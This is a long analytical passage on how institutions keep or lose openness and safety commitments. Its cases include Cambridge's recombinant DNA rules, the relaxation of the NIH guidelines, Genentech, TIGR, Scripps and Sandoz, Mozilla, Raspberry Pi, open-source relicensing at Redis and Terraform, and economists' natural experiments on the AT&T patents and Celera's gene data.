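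In 1980 Biogen, which Gilbert had helped to found, became the first big company to face the ordinance when it announced plans for a plant. The Harvard Crimson's *Hospitality Cambridge Style* (1980) reported that the council reopened the question and that strict new rules might drive Biogen away. In April 1981 the council voted eight to one to allow large-scale work if companies followed the NIH guidelines, accepted annual inspections and helped pay for the inspectors. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* quoted one councillor, Sandra Graham, as asking, "Why should we pay for the profits of private industry?"

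Biogen still opened in Cambridge in 1983. Cambridge Day describes the city's system for companies as stricter than the original rules for universities. The stricter system seems to have attracted business, perhaps because companies knew in advance what they would have to do. The historian Robin Scheffler, in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, found that neighbouring towns copied the rules, and that the state's biotechnology council and property developers eventually joined those asking for them. But Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT, and a town without them might have lost Biogen.

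### Why the federal rules loosened

While Cambridge was extending its rules, NIH was relaxing the national ones. Johnson's (1982) briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, lists the steps.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Revised guidelines take a more flexible form and include a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Less containment for many experiments with a laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, used in about 80% of studies; many researchers now notify a local committee instead of NIH |
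| November 1980 | Containment falls again, and researchers have less to report |
| July 1981 | Experiments with K-12 become exempt |
| April 1982 | A further revision; the rules stay mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

After the November 1980 change, institutions also no longer had to file a document with NIH for the riskiest 15 to 20% of experiments. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that this essentially ended central monitoring.

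Susan Wright, a historian at the University of Michigan, thinks commercial interest drove the relaxation of recombinant DNA controls. *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright, 2016) traces the rise and fall of these controls in the United States and Britain. Wright argues that the science stayed uncertain throughout, so the evidence alone could not have determined policy, and that within a few years officials' main concern shifted from preventing a disaster to clearing the way for industry. The timing fits this account, since *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one early cloning experiment alarmed scientists and encouraged entrepreneurs at the same time.

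Most of the scientists involved give a different account. Fredrickson writes that the guidelines needed revising within six months because the molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection. Those experts thought it very unlikely that K-12 could ever cause an epidemic. Researchers also showed that bacteria exchange genes in nature. Tests published in 1977 found that pBR322, which the UCSF group had used in violation of the rules, was safer than the certified alternatives. Cook-Deegan wrote in 1997 that the feared hazards had not proved substantial.

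The later safety record supports the scientists' view of how large the risk was. It is weaker evidence of why officials acted when they did, since they could have been right about the risk and still acted for commercial reasons. The strongest evidence against a purely commercial explanation is that pressure for change came early, from university researchers who wanted to get on with their experiments. NIH's committee also voted in 1979 to make the rules binding on companies, which would be surprising if industry controlled it.

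Wright's argument is more convincing about manufacturing. Experiments with K-12 in a flask could show that the bacterium was feeble, but they provided little evidence about leaks from a large tank or workers breathing in hormone-making bacteria. Critics of the exemptions told the health secretary in January 1980 that nobody had studied those risks. By then NIH's committee was already granting exemptions without evidence about safety at large scale, and it still had no fermentation expert. Cambridge kept inspecting its companies and the industry still grew there, so the industry probably did not need rules that loose.

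### Genentech lets its scientists publish

Most drug companies in the 1970s kept their research to themselves. In *Genentech* (2011), the historian Sally Smith Hughes writes that Boyer insisted that Genentech's scientists publish, and that Swanson came to agree as long as patent applications were filed first. In December 1977 the company published its first success, a bacterium that made the hormone somatostatin, in *Science*. It published its insulin work in early 1979.

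Letting scientists publish helped Genentech compete with universities for young biologists, who would not have joined a company that kept their work secret. In Aghion and colleagues' terms, the policy lowered the extra pay a company must offer scientists to leave academia. Papers published after a patent application revealed little more, since the application already had to describe the invention.

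Genentech kept publishing after it became rich. Its shares went on sale in October 1980 at $35 and passed $80 within the hour, and the Swiss company Roche bought a majority stake in 1990 for $2.1 billion. This is good evidence that a company can keep publishing after commercial success. But because Genentech had patents, publishing seldom hurt its business, so its record doesn't show that it would have published even if doing so reduced its profits. Such companies usually keep secret the knowledge that patents protect badly, such as how to run a fermentation plant.

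A published paper can also mislead. In 1999 Peter Seeburg, who had moved from UCSF to Genentech, testified that Genentech had used growth-hormone DNA he took from the university and that a 1979 paper had misstated the DNA's source. David Goeddel, the colleague who led the work, denied this. Genentech settled with the university for $200 million that November without admitting wrongdoing.

### A nonprofit with a commercial partner

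The Institute for Genomic Research (TIGR) was a nonprofit whose contract gave a company a say over when it published. Craig Venter, a biologist who had left NIH, founded it in Maryland in 1992. Investors promised it $70 million, later raised to $85 million, and set up a company, Human Genome Sciences, to sell what it found. In 1993 the drug company SmithKline Beecham paid $125 million for a stake in Human Genome Sciences and access to its data.

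Under the contract, Human Genome Sciences could examine TIGR's data for six months before publication, and for up to a year if a gene looked useful for a drug. University scientists who wanted to see the human gene data had to offer the company first rights to any discoveries they made with it. The nondistribution constraint barred TIGR from paying out its surplus to the people who ran it, but it did not apply to Venter's shares in Human Genome Sciences, which were worth about $13 million by early 1994.

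TIGR published a good deal, including the first complete genome of a free-living organism, the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae*, in July 1995. But Venter and William Haseltine, who ran Human Genome Sciences, fought over publication delays. The two organizations ended their contract in June 1997, and TIGR gave up about $38 million in future payments.

TIGR's decision to give up $38 million for the right to publish is some evidence of its commitment to open science, though by then it had federal grants to fall back on, and Human Genome Sciences was saving $38 million on data it may no longer have needed. A year later Venter became the head of Celera, a company that sold access to the human genome, and economists have since measured how its data terms affected later research.

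### Scripps and Sandoz

The Scripps Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, nearly signed away far more. In December 1992 it agreed to give the Swiss drug company Sandoz first rights to license almost everything Scripps discovered, including government-funded work, in return for $300 million over ten years, starting in 1997.

The Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 let institutions own patents on inventions they made with federal grants, and it did not clearly forbid them from promising all of those inventions to one company. But Scripps received more from NIH each year than the $30 million Sandoz was offering, and NIH's director, Bernadine Healy, objected publicly. Representative Ron Wyden held hearings in 1993, where members of Congress asked why taxpayers should fund research for a single foreign company.

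Scripps and Sandoz rewrote the deal in 1994. Sandoz would now pay $100 million over five years, with an option to continue, for first rights to just under half of the institute's discoveries. An outside funder with money at stake had changed an agreement that Scripps's board had accepted. But the funder had to know about the deal to act, and this one was large enough to make the newspapers. Smaller contracts with similar terms might have gone unnoticed, and later surveys of academic biologists suggest that companies often delayed publication.

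### A laboratory that earned royalties and stayed public

The Medical Research Council (MRC), which distributes British government money for medical research, runs the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England. In 1975 two scientists there, César Milstein and Georges Köhler, found a way to make unlimited amounts of a single antibody, a protein that recognizes one target. They published the method without patenting it, because the government body responsible for patents saw no immediate use for it. Antibodies made with methods based on theirs became some of the world's most profitable drugs.

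The laboratory became more careful about patents. In the 1980s Gregory Winter, one of its biologists, developed ways to make mouse antibodies acceptable to the human body, and the MRC patented them and licensed them to many companies. Winter then helped found Cambridge Antibody Technology, which worked with a German company on Humira, an arthritis drug that became the world's best-selling medicine. In 2005 Abbott, the American company that sold Humira, settled a royalty dispute by paying $255 million, which went to the organizations behind the technology, including the MRC and Scripps.

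The royalties did not turn the laboratory into a drug company. They went to the MRC, which still paid the scientists and reviewed their work every five years, mainly for scientific quality. Some of the money helped pay for a £212 million building that opened in 2013. Separate companies developed the drugs, and researchers who preferred that work could leave to do it. LifeArc, a charity that began as an offshoot of the MRC, sold royalty rights to the cancer drug Keytruda for about $1.3 billion in 2019, and that money did not go into the laboratory's payroll either.

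The laboratory did become less open. Milstein had given cells to colleagues who asked for them, and a later generation filed patents before publishing. But it did not become secretive, and its purpose stayed the same. A British government short of money could still have cut its grant and told it to live on royalties, so its protection from mission drift depended on ministers and the MRC continuing to pay.

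### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Who could enforce it | Costly test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines for grant holders | NIH, by stopping grants | UCSF's insulin experiments, 1977 | Researchers broke the rules; no penalty |
| Companies' voluntary compliance | Nobody | None known | No known breach, but little inspection |
| Cambridge ordinance | City officials, by fines or closure | Biogen's planned plant, 1980–81 | Council kept and extended the rules |
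| Genentech's publication policy | The company's managers | Few, because patents came first | Scientists kept publishing |
| TIGR's nonprofit status | Its board | Company's right to delay papers | Delays until TIGR left, forgoing $38 million |
| NIH's objection to the Sandoz deal | NIH and Congress | A $300 million offer | Scripps accepted less money for fewer rights |
| Public funding of the Laboratory of Molecular Biology | The MRC | Large antibody royalties | Research mission continued; more patenting |

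NIH appears twice in the table with opposite results, although its power came from grants both times. In the Scripps case, NIH's director publicly objected to a contract that would have been impossible to hide. In the UCSF case, NIH's deputy director learned of a breach privately, and the office in charge heard nothing for six months. Whether an enforcer uses its power seems to depend a good deal on who else knows about the case. NIH also existed to promote research, as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, and NIH's director said in 1980 that the agency should not act as a regulator at all.

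Cambridge's officials had no such conflict, although they stood to gain tax revenue from new companies. Their rules tied permission to where the work happened, so a laboratory could not avoid them by changing its funding. But the city could not stop a laboratory from moving its work elsewhere, as Gilbert's team did for a few weeks in 1978.

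## Open-source projects: foundations, licences and the right to copy

An open-source licence gives everyone who receives a copy of the software a lasting right to use the code, change it and pass it on. An organization that has released code this way cannot revoke that right, but it can keep later versions to itself. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted about 18 projects that companies had moved since 2018 to licences that do not qualify as open source.

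### Money and control

A permissive licence, like the one Berkeley put on its version of Unix, lets people do almost anything with the code, including building it into a closed product. Copyleft licences are stricter and require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms. The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License, or GPL.

Because anyone can copy open-source software for free, its developers usually earn money from something related to it. Mozilla sells the default search position in its Firefox browser. Other companies sell hardware, support, extra features or hosting, which means running the software on their own servers for a fee. Hosting causes the most conflict, as Foster and Germonprez (2026) explain in *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already have the servers and the customers, so they can profit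 from a program that a much smaller company pays people to write.

Control of a project may be split among different people. The copyright owner sets the terms for future versions, the trademark owner decides who may use the name, and the developers' employer decides what they work on. A board above them sets the budget and can sell the whole business.

### Mozilla

The Mozilla Foundation, a charity, owns the company that makes Firefox, so no outside shareholder can press the company for profit. But Mozilla gets most of its money from Google, the browser's default search engine. Eric Muhlheim, Mozilla's chief financial officer, testified in May 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90% of revenue and that Google paid about 85% of that, which puts Google's share at roughly three-quarters of the total.

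Mozilla has tried to replace Google as its main source of revenue. It made Yahoo the default search engine in Firefox in the United States in 2014, then went back to Google in 2017. Mitchell Baker, Mozilla's chief executive at the time of her testimony, told a court in 2023 that the switch to Yahoo had failed.

Baker was testifying in the government's antitrust case against Google. The judge found that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying for default positions. In September 2025 he limited exclusive deals but refused to ban the payments, and both sides appealed, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened*. Mozilla warned the appeals court in August 2026 that a ban could force it to "exit the browser and browser engine markets", according to MediaPost's *Tougher Google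 Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026). The same week, another brief, described in the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability* (2026), asked the court to ban the payments.

Pfeffer and Salancik's theory of dependence predicts this behaviour. A charity that exists to keep the internet open was defending payments that a court had just tied to a monopoly. Mozilla also had an argument that fits its mission. Firefox runs on one of the few browser engines (the software that turns a page's code into what people see) that Google and Apple do not control, and TechCentral.ie (2026) summarizes Mozilla's view that losing this engine would give large technology companies more power over the internet. Because Mozilla had both financial and mission reasons to file the brief, the filing is weak evidence of which mattered more. A decision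 that forced Mozilla to choose between them would be stronger evidence.

The dispute over privacy is a clearer case. On its website, Mozilla used to answer the question of whether Firefox sold personal data with "Nope. Never have, never will." In February 2025 it removed that answer and published terms of use with a clause that seemed to give it a broad licence over whatever people typed into the browser. Many users concluded that Mozilla was preparing to sell their data. Mozilla rewrote the clause within days. It explained that some laws, such as California's, define a sale broadly, and that it shared some data with partners, for example for advertisements on the new-tab page, to keep Firefox commercially viable.

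By its own account, Mozilla shared users' data before it changed the wording of its promise. Drift would produce that order of events, although the drift may have been small. Mozilla said it removed identifying details or combined people's data before sharing it, and many users would not call that selling. A browser that carried advertisements was always going to find it hard to keep a promise containing the word "never".

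Mozilla's plans for AI have divided its supporters too. Anthony Enzor-DeMarco, who became chief executive in December 2025, said Firefox would become a modern AI browser. Mozilla argues that the alternative is to let "Big AI" define how the internet works, and it has promised users a way to refuse AI altogether. In early 2026, after complaints, Firefox added a single switch that blocks its AI features. *Startpage wins built-in Firefox search slot in 5 European countries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in August Firefox began offering AI answers powered by a company called Exa. The next month Mozilla released a redesign meant to attract people outside its usual base of privacy and open-web enthusiasts, according to dpa-AFX's *Firefox Redesign Targets Broader Audience As Mozilla Pushes Beyond Privacy-Focused Users* (2026).

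Critics reply that the remaining users often chose Firefox to avoid AI features. It is unclear whether the strategy is working. TechSpot's *Firefox has an ambitious new roadmap* (2026) described a browser losing millions of users a month in June, while Cubbins (2026), in *Latest desktop browser stats suggest Firefox is losing steam*, put its desktop share at 5.64% in November, up from 4.26% a year earlier. Mozilla's stated purpose is an open internet, which does not rule out AI, so for now this looks like a change of means rather than of purpose.

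Mozilla may have turned down substantial revenue to stay true to its mission. Enzor-DeMarco told The Verge in December 2025 that Firefox could earn an estimated $150 million by blocking ad blockers, and that he did not want to do it because it felt off-mission. That is a large sum for Mozilla, but many users would probably leave if Firefox blocked their ad blockers, so the real sacrifice may be much smaller.

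### Raspberry Pi

The Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British charity that teaches young people about computing, used its breakout product to become less dependent on that product. Its trading company sells small, cheap computers that run a version of Linux, the open-source operating system, but does not publish full designs for its main boards. The charity's central promise was about education more than openness.

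Until 2024 the Raspberry Pi company gave the Raspberry Pi Foundation a share of its profits, nearly $50 million in total. The Foundation raised over $60 million more from donors, sponsors and contracts. According to Raspberry Pi Official Magazine's *Raspberry Pi goes public*, the company was listed on the stock market so that the Foundation could sell some shares and fund itself partly from an endowment instead of waiting for each year's profits.

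Raspberry Pi reported that its listing in June 2024 raised £143.1 million for the Foundation and £31.4 million for the company, and left the Foundation with 46.7% of the shares. In April 2026 the Foundation sold another 10.9 million shares at 550 pence each, nearly twice the listing price. The chip designer Arm bought £50 million of the £60 million on offer, according to Alliance News' *Arm takes up most of GBP60 million Raspberry Pi share sale* (2026), and the Foundation's stake fell to 41%.

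Civil Society's *Income at tech education charity falls* reports that the endowment held £144.6 million at the end of 2025. Spending 4% of that a year would give the trustees about £5.8 million, compared with the average of roughly $4 million a year that the company had donated since its first computer went on sale in 2012. The endowment also pays out regardless of computer sales, which makes it the kind of reserve an organization should build under Michels's theory of survival.

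In exchange, the Foundation gave up its majority. With 41% it can block changes that require a three-quarters vote under British law, such as rewriting the company's constitution, but it can no longer choose the directors alone. Even when the Foundation held a majority, the company did not always put hobbyists and schools first. During the 2022 chip shortage, its chief executive, Eben Upton, said it was prioritizing industrial customers because people's livelihoods were at stake.

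The educational work has continued since the listing. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Annual Review 2025* reports that 11,980 young people from 41 countries took part in Coolest Projects, the Foundation's event where they show things they have made. Two years is too short to know what the listed company will do when its shareholders and the charity disagree.

### How a company closes the next version

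Mozilla and Raspberry Pi changed a good deal without touching a software licence. Companies that own a project outright can change the licence itself, in a process called relicensing. Usually it goes like this:

1. Programmers own the copyright in the code they write, even when they contribute it to somebody else's project.
2. The company asks outside programmers to sign a contributor licence agreement before it will accept their work. Some agreements transfer the copyright. Others leave it with the programmers but allow the company to release the code on any terms it likes.
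3. The company now has enough rights over every line. The public licence limits what everyone else may do, but the owner doesn't need a licence for its own code.
4. The company publishes its next version on stricter terms.
5. Earlier versions keep their old terms, because the company has already granted those rights to everybody who has a copy.
6. Other people copy the last open version and go on developing it. They have to pick a new name, since the company still owns the old one.

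Programmers call this kind of copy a fork. Anyone with an old version under a permissive licence may change, sell and republish it without the company's permission, usually as long as they keep the original copyright notice.

The agreement in step 2 can defeat copyleft. A speaker reported by LWN, a news site about Linux, called the result an asymmetry, because everybody has the freedoms in the GPL but only one party can also sell the code on closed terms. The record of actual changes supports this. *Why Memory Components Fail* (Dmitrenko, 2026) catalogued 105 projects and found that about 39% of permissively licensed projects with a single corporate owner had narrowed what they offered for free at least once since 2018, compared with about 40% of copyleft projects with a single owner.

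Dmitrenko traces every licence change in the catalogue to contributor agreements. This is too strong for permissive code, because a permissive licence already allows anyone to release later versions on closed terms. The database project Redis changed its licence in 2024, although it had only asked contributors to accept its permissive BSD licence. A copyleft project without a contributor agreement is much harder to close, because the company would need each outside author's consent or have to rewrite that author's code.

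### Terraform, Redis and Elasticsearch

HashiCorp makes Terraform, a tool that sets up servers from written instructions. On 10 August 2023 the company moved Terraform from the Mozilla Public License, a mild form of copyleft, to the Business Source License. This licence lets anyone read and modify the code but requires the owner's approval for production use, and each version becomes open source after four years at most (*Open Source at a Crossroads*, 2025). HashiCorp gave blanket approval to everyone except companies competing with its paid products. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals signed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reconsider. When it refused, some of them started OpenTofu under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many shared projects. IBM bought HashiCorp in February 2025.

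In 2018 the owner of Redis, software that keeps data in a computer's memory for quick access, promised in writing that the core software would always stay under the BSD licence. That year the owner restricted some add-on modules, and in November 2022 it restricted them further, according to Goodwin's *Moving Away from Open Source* (2024). On 20 March 2024 it restricted the core as well. The new terms stop other companies from selling Redis as a service unless they meet conditions that most would find unacceptable. Eight days later, developers from several companies launched a fork called Valkey from the last open version. The 2018 promise was an openness norm without a safeguard, because nobody had the right to enforce it.

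Elastic, whose Elasticsearch software searches large collections of data, dropped its open-source licence in February 2021, blaming Amazon for profiting from the software without collaborating. Amazon forked it that April as OpenSearch. In August 2024 Elastic added a copyleft licence, the AGPL, which also covers companies that let people use modified software over a network. Redis did the same in May 2025, so both are open source again. The AGPL is stricter than their original licences, however, and as owners they can still change the terms for future versions. Their forks have also continued, and Amazon handed OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation in September 2024.

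Foster blames pressure from investors who wanted a better return, and Dmitrenko thinks that licence changes tend to follow financial trouble. Neither explanation fits the story of a company that grew rich and lost interest in its principles. The software was a breakout product, with many users and a good name, but cloud companies were collecting much of the revenue. Foster also quotes Dirk Riehle, who studies open-source businesses and thinks that vendors need the goodwill of open source less once a product has matured. If so, a product's success makes it easier for the vendor to break its promise.

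### Contributors and revenue afterwards

Foster compared who was writing the code before and after each change. The table includes only people who made at least ten commits (recorded edits to the code) to Elasticsearch, or five to Terraform or Redis, in the period.

| Project | Period | Owner's employees | Outsiders | Outsiders' share of all commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | Year before | 67 | 3 | 1% |
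| Elasticsearch | Year after | 65 | 2 | 1% |
| Terraform | Year before | 21 | 2 | 1% |
| Terraform | Year after | 24 | 2 | 1% |
| Redis | Year before | 6 | 12 | 54% |
| Redis | Six months after | 7 | 0 | 0% |

Elastic and HashiCorp had few outside contributors to lose. Redis lost all of its regular outside contributors, and most of them moved to Valkey. Within six months, Valkey had 29 regular contributors from 10 organizations, 18 of whom had worked on Redis. OpenTofu drew 31 regular contributors from 11 organizations in its first year. None had contributed to Terraform, so a fork can survive without the original programmers. Amazon's staff wrote 80% of the new lines in OpenSearch in its first year and 63% in the year to September 2024.

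Lumbard, Afzali and Link (2026), in *Before and After the Switch*, compared the year before relicensing with the year after at Terraform, MongoDB, Kibana and Schema Registry. Activity held steady or fell slightly, and they found no mass departure of the most active outside contributors. The owners' employees had been doing most of the work on all four projects, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Foster's result for Redis. Relicensing seems to drive outside contributors away mainly where a company had relied on them.

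Evidence on moves in the other direction is mixed. Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects*, found that projects written in C became less active after moving from a restrictive licence to a permissive one, while Python projects became more active. They studied open-source projects in general rather than companies protecting a product, so their findings are weak evidence about HashiCorp or Redis.

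Financial gains from changing the licence are hard to find. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) examined MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, all of which had gone public. Revenue kept growing after the change, at about the same rate as before where earlier figures existed. MongoDB's market value rose enormously, Elastic's rose moderately and HashiCorp's fell. None of the four was profitable. RedMonk warns that it cannot know what would have happened without the change. That limit is important because a licence that only stopped Amazon from taking customers would also produce steady growth.

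In February 2024 Buoyant, which writes Linkerd, a program that manages traffic between other programs, kept the source code open but reserved the tested, ready-to-run releases for customers. By October, Foster and Germonprez note, the company had announced that its recurring revenue had doubled, that it was profitable and that it had hired more people to maintain the free code. These are the company's own figures, but if they are right, restricting the releases paid for more work on the open code.

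### Neutral foundations and scattered copyright

A company can give up control of a project by transferring it to a neutral foundation. In Dmitrenko's catalogue, 23 of 50 projects with a single owner and venture-capital funding had at least one adverse event between 2018 and May 2026, compared with 1 of 40 projects under a foundation and without venture funding. Adverse events include restrictive licences, features moved into a paid product and abandoned open editions. No foundation project of any kind in the catalogue moved to a restrictive licence.

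Those are rates of 46% and 2.5%, and reclassifying a few disputed cases would not close the gap. Selection might explain a good part of it, though. A company that wants to keep the option of charging for its software has good reason not to donate it to a foundation, so foundations probably receive projects whose owners were never going to relicense. The sample was also not random, and one researcher chose and classified it.

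A better test of this safeguard came in April 2025, when Synadia, the main company behind the messaging software NATS, tried to withdraw it from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation and put it under the Business Source License. But projects transfer their trademark when they join, and the Linux Foundation, the parent body, kept the NATS name. The two sides reached a settlement on 1 May. NATS stayed open, and Synadia kept the right to sell a separate product under the stricter licence. The safeguard held against an owner with money at stake, and it relied more on the trademark than on the copyright.

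Linkerd belonged to the same foundation, but the foundation's rules did not stop Buoyant. The company employed all of the project's maintainers, and nothing in the foundation's charter required Buoyant to publish finished releases. Foster and Germonprez therefore advise users to look for projects whose maintainers work for several different employers.

The Apache Software Foundation, a charity that hosts hundreds of projects, also requires contributor agreements, but contributors grant the rights to the charity instead of a company. LinkedIn gave the foundation Kafka, a system for moving streams of data, in 2011. The engineers who created Kafka later founded Confluent. When Confluent tightened its licences in December 2018, it could do so only for the tools it owned.

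No single organization holds the copyright to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Thousands of programmers, most of them working for competing companies, each keep the copyright in their own contributions under the GPL. Anyone who wanted to close the kernel would have to get permission from all of them or replace their work. This is probably the strongest safeguard of openness in software, but it also makes adopting a better licence almost as hard as adopting a worse one. Volunteers and rival companies share the PostgreSQL database in a similar way. Its licence is permissive, so companies do sell closed versions, but none of them can close the original.

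### Budgets

An open licence covers code that has already been published, but it does not oblige anyone to write more or to publish new code promptly. Perforce, which bought the server-management tool Puppet, kept the licence but slowed its public releases, so the free version is now several releases behind the paid one. Users responded in January 2025 with a fork called OpenVox.

In August 2020 Mozilla cut about 250 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff, including most of the people building Servo, an experimental browser engine its researchers had begun in 2012. Because Servo's code was open, the project could move to the Linux Foundation that November, and the Spanish company Igalia took up its development in 2023. The licence kept the code available but did not oblige Mozilla to keep funding the research. An AI company that publishes its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training)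 could likewise close its safety team and keep publishing weights.

The Mozilla Foundation, the charity that owns the company, also made cuts. TechCrunch reported in late 2024 that it was laying off 30% of its staff and dropping its advocacy division. For 2023, Mozilla listed $18.6 million in royalties to the Foundation from the company and other Mozilla businesses, and $7.8 million in donations and grants. The company was earning several hundred million dollars a year, so only a few per cent of that reached the Foundation. The Foundation's directors could have asked for more, but they left most of the money in the browser, which also serves the mission, and nobody outside Mozilla had the right to overrule them.

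## Natural experiments on opening and closing research

Case histories can show that an organization opened or closed its research, but not how much other researchers gained or lost as a result. Economists have estimated this from natural experiments, events that changed access to some inventions but not to similar ones. In 1956, for example, a court made AT&T's existing patents free to license, and after 2001 a public project released human genes that a company had been selling access to. These comparisons give a rough estimate of what is lost when an openness norm ends. They are little help in explaining why organizations drift, because in most of them somebody outside the organization changed the access.

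### How a matched comparison works

The number of inventions that used AT&T's patents would have changed after 1956 even without the decree, because inventors lose interest in a patent as it ages and electronics was growing quickly. Comparing the counts before and after the decree would therefore be misleading. The decree's effect is the difference between the actual count and the count there would have been without it, and nobody can observe the latter.

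Watzinger and colleagues estimated the missing figure from other companies' patents. For each AT&T patent published before 1949, they looked for patents from the same year and technology class that had received as many citations by the time the government sued. They matched 4,533 AT&T patents with 70,180 others, then counted how often later patents from other companies cited each group. Inventors still had to cite any AT&T patent they built on, even when they could use it for free.

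| Citations per patent per year | 1949–54 | 1955–60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |
| AT&T patents, if they had followed the matched ones | 0.179 | 0.115 | −0.064 |
| AT&T patents, actual | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |

Annual citations per matched patent fell by 0.064 as the patents aged. If citations to AT&T's patents had fallen by the same amount, they would have reached 0.115 per patent per year. They fell only to 0.135, so the difference-in-differences estimate of the decree's effect is 0.020, or 17% of 0.115. If the effect was the same for every patent, it adds up to about 940 extra citations over six years across all 7,820 freed patents.

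The estimate assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the decree. Nobody can check this directly, but the evidence favours it. The groups tracked each other closely from 1949 to 1954. The gap opened in 1955, after AT&T had offered to license its patents, and closed around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT already exchanged patents with AT&T, so they gained nothing from the free licences. They did not cite AT&T's patents more, as they should have if its technology had simply become more popular.

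### Who used the freed patents

Most of the gain came from newcomers. Citations from young, small companies and individual inventors rose by 32%, and those from everybody else by about 6%. Before the decree, AT&T charged royalties of 1% to 6% of sales and gave lower rates to companies that had patents to offer in exchange, which put companies with few patents at a disadvantage.

Almost all the extra citations came from outside telecommunications, a result that Watzinger and colleagues kept in the version they published in 2020. In a shorter summary, they explain that rivals in telephone equipment still had few customers because AT&T's local companies refused to connect telephones made by other companies.

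Citations are an imperfect measure of invention, since patent examiners add some of them and many useful improvements never become patents. The decree also barred AT&T from most other industries, which might have encouraged newcomers by itself. But General Electric and RCA also benefited from the ban and did not cite AT&T's patents more.

The working paper also reports a larger, longer-lasting effect. Patenting rose by about 25% in narrow technology categories that contained a freed AT&T patent, compared with similar categories that did not. This estimate is less convincing because the gap began to open in 1953, a year before AT&T made its offer.

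### The transistor licences

Nagler and colleagues used the same method to study AT&T's decision to license the transistor in 1952. They started with 110 patents by members of the group that developed the transistor, excluded those delayed by wartime secrecy, and found matches for 72 of the rest. From 1953 until the patents expired, the licences raised citations by about 135% of the average for the matched patents. The same calculation for AT&T's other patents after the 1956 decree gives an increase of about 17%.

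The transistor was also useful in more fields. Over 40% of the extra citations came from patents in technologies other than the cited patent's own, whereas AT&T's ordinary patents gained almost no citations from other technologies. Access seems to have mattered more than price, since citations did not rise further when the decree cut the royalty on these patents to zero. The companies that attended AT&T's symposia increased their citations most in proportion to their usual patenting, but inventors who had not attended accounted for most of the total increase.

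Nagler and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses:

- Nothing is really comparable to the transistor. The most-cited patent in their comparison group covers a television apparatus made by RCA.
- They cannot tell whether the licences led to new inventions or only brought them forward by some years.
- AT&T sold the licence and the training together, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

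To address comparability, they also compared the citations that the same transistor patent received from inside and outside telecommunications. The gain appeared only outside telecommunications, where AT&T's rivals could find customers.

This is a weaker natural experiment than the decree because AT&T also chose the date, and it taught other companies to manufacture transistors once it had worked out how to make them. Citations may therefore have risen partly because the transistor had become practical. The comparison between fields does not rule this out, since a practical transistor would also have attracted more inventors to the fields where they could sell products.

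### The break-up of 1984

The break-up of AT&T helped other companies mainly by giving them access to customers, not research. The newly independent local companies could buy equipment from anyone, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares technologies in which AT&T had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with closely related ones in which it had received fewer. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in AT&T's technologies than the comparison predicted (plausible range 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 extra a year.

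The main difficulty is that a lot else changed at the same time. Federal regulators adopted new rules for data services in 1980, software became easier to patent in 1981, and a new court for patent appeals opened in 1982. When Watzinger and Schnitzer left out software and data patents, the increase was still 16%. Other telecommunications companies also raised their research spending from about 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983, so they were probably doing more research, not just filing more patents. Together with the 1956 result, this suggests that newcomers in telecommunications had needed customers more than they needed AT&T's patents.

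### Celera's genes

Celera provides the best evidence of what happens when an organization restricts access. The publicly funded Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to sequence all human DNA. In 1996 the heads of its largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. American policy had previously allowed six months. Laboratories that ignored the rule could expect their next grant applications to suffer.

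Celera, the company Craig Venter ran after leaving TIGR, set out in May 1998 to sequence the human genome within three years. It and the public project both published drafts in February 2001. Anyone could view Celera's data, and academics could use it for noncommercial research, but nobody could redistribute it. Companies had to negotiate a licence to turn it into a product. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory. The public project was going to release the same genes by 2003, but Venter said subscribers "didn't want to wait for it."

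*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010) compares the genes that only Celera had sequenced by 2001 with those the public project released that year.

| Outcome | Celera's genes (1,682) | Public project's genes (2,851) |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers per gene, 2001–09 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least a tentative link to a disease or other trait | 40% | 56% |
| Well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
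| Used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These differences overstate the effect of Celera's terms. The public project had first sequenced genes already known to matter in medicine, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. When Williams adjusted for how many papers had mentioned each gene before 2001, the gap shrank from 0.88 papers per gene to 0.33.

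Williams then followed the same genes over time and found that papers about a Celera gene increased in the year the public project released it and stayed at the higher level. Williams also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. The two groups had attracted similar attention before 2001, so which genes spent an extra year under Celera's terms was close to random. The number of new papers a year soon evened out, but researchers continued to know less about the genes released later, although this difference was statistically clear in only some years. The pattern is consistent with the extra year causing a loss of about a year of research that was never made up.

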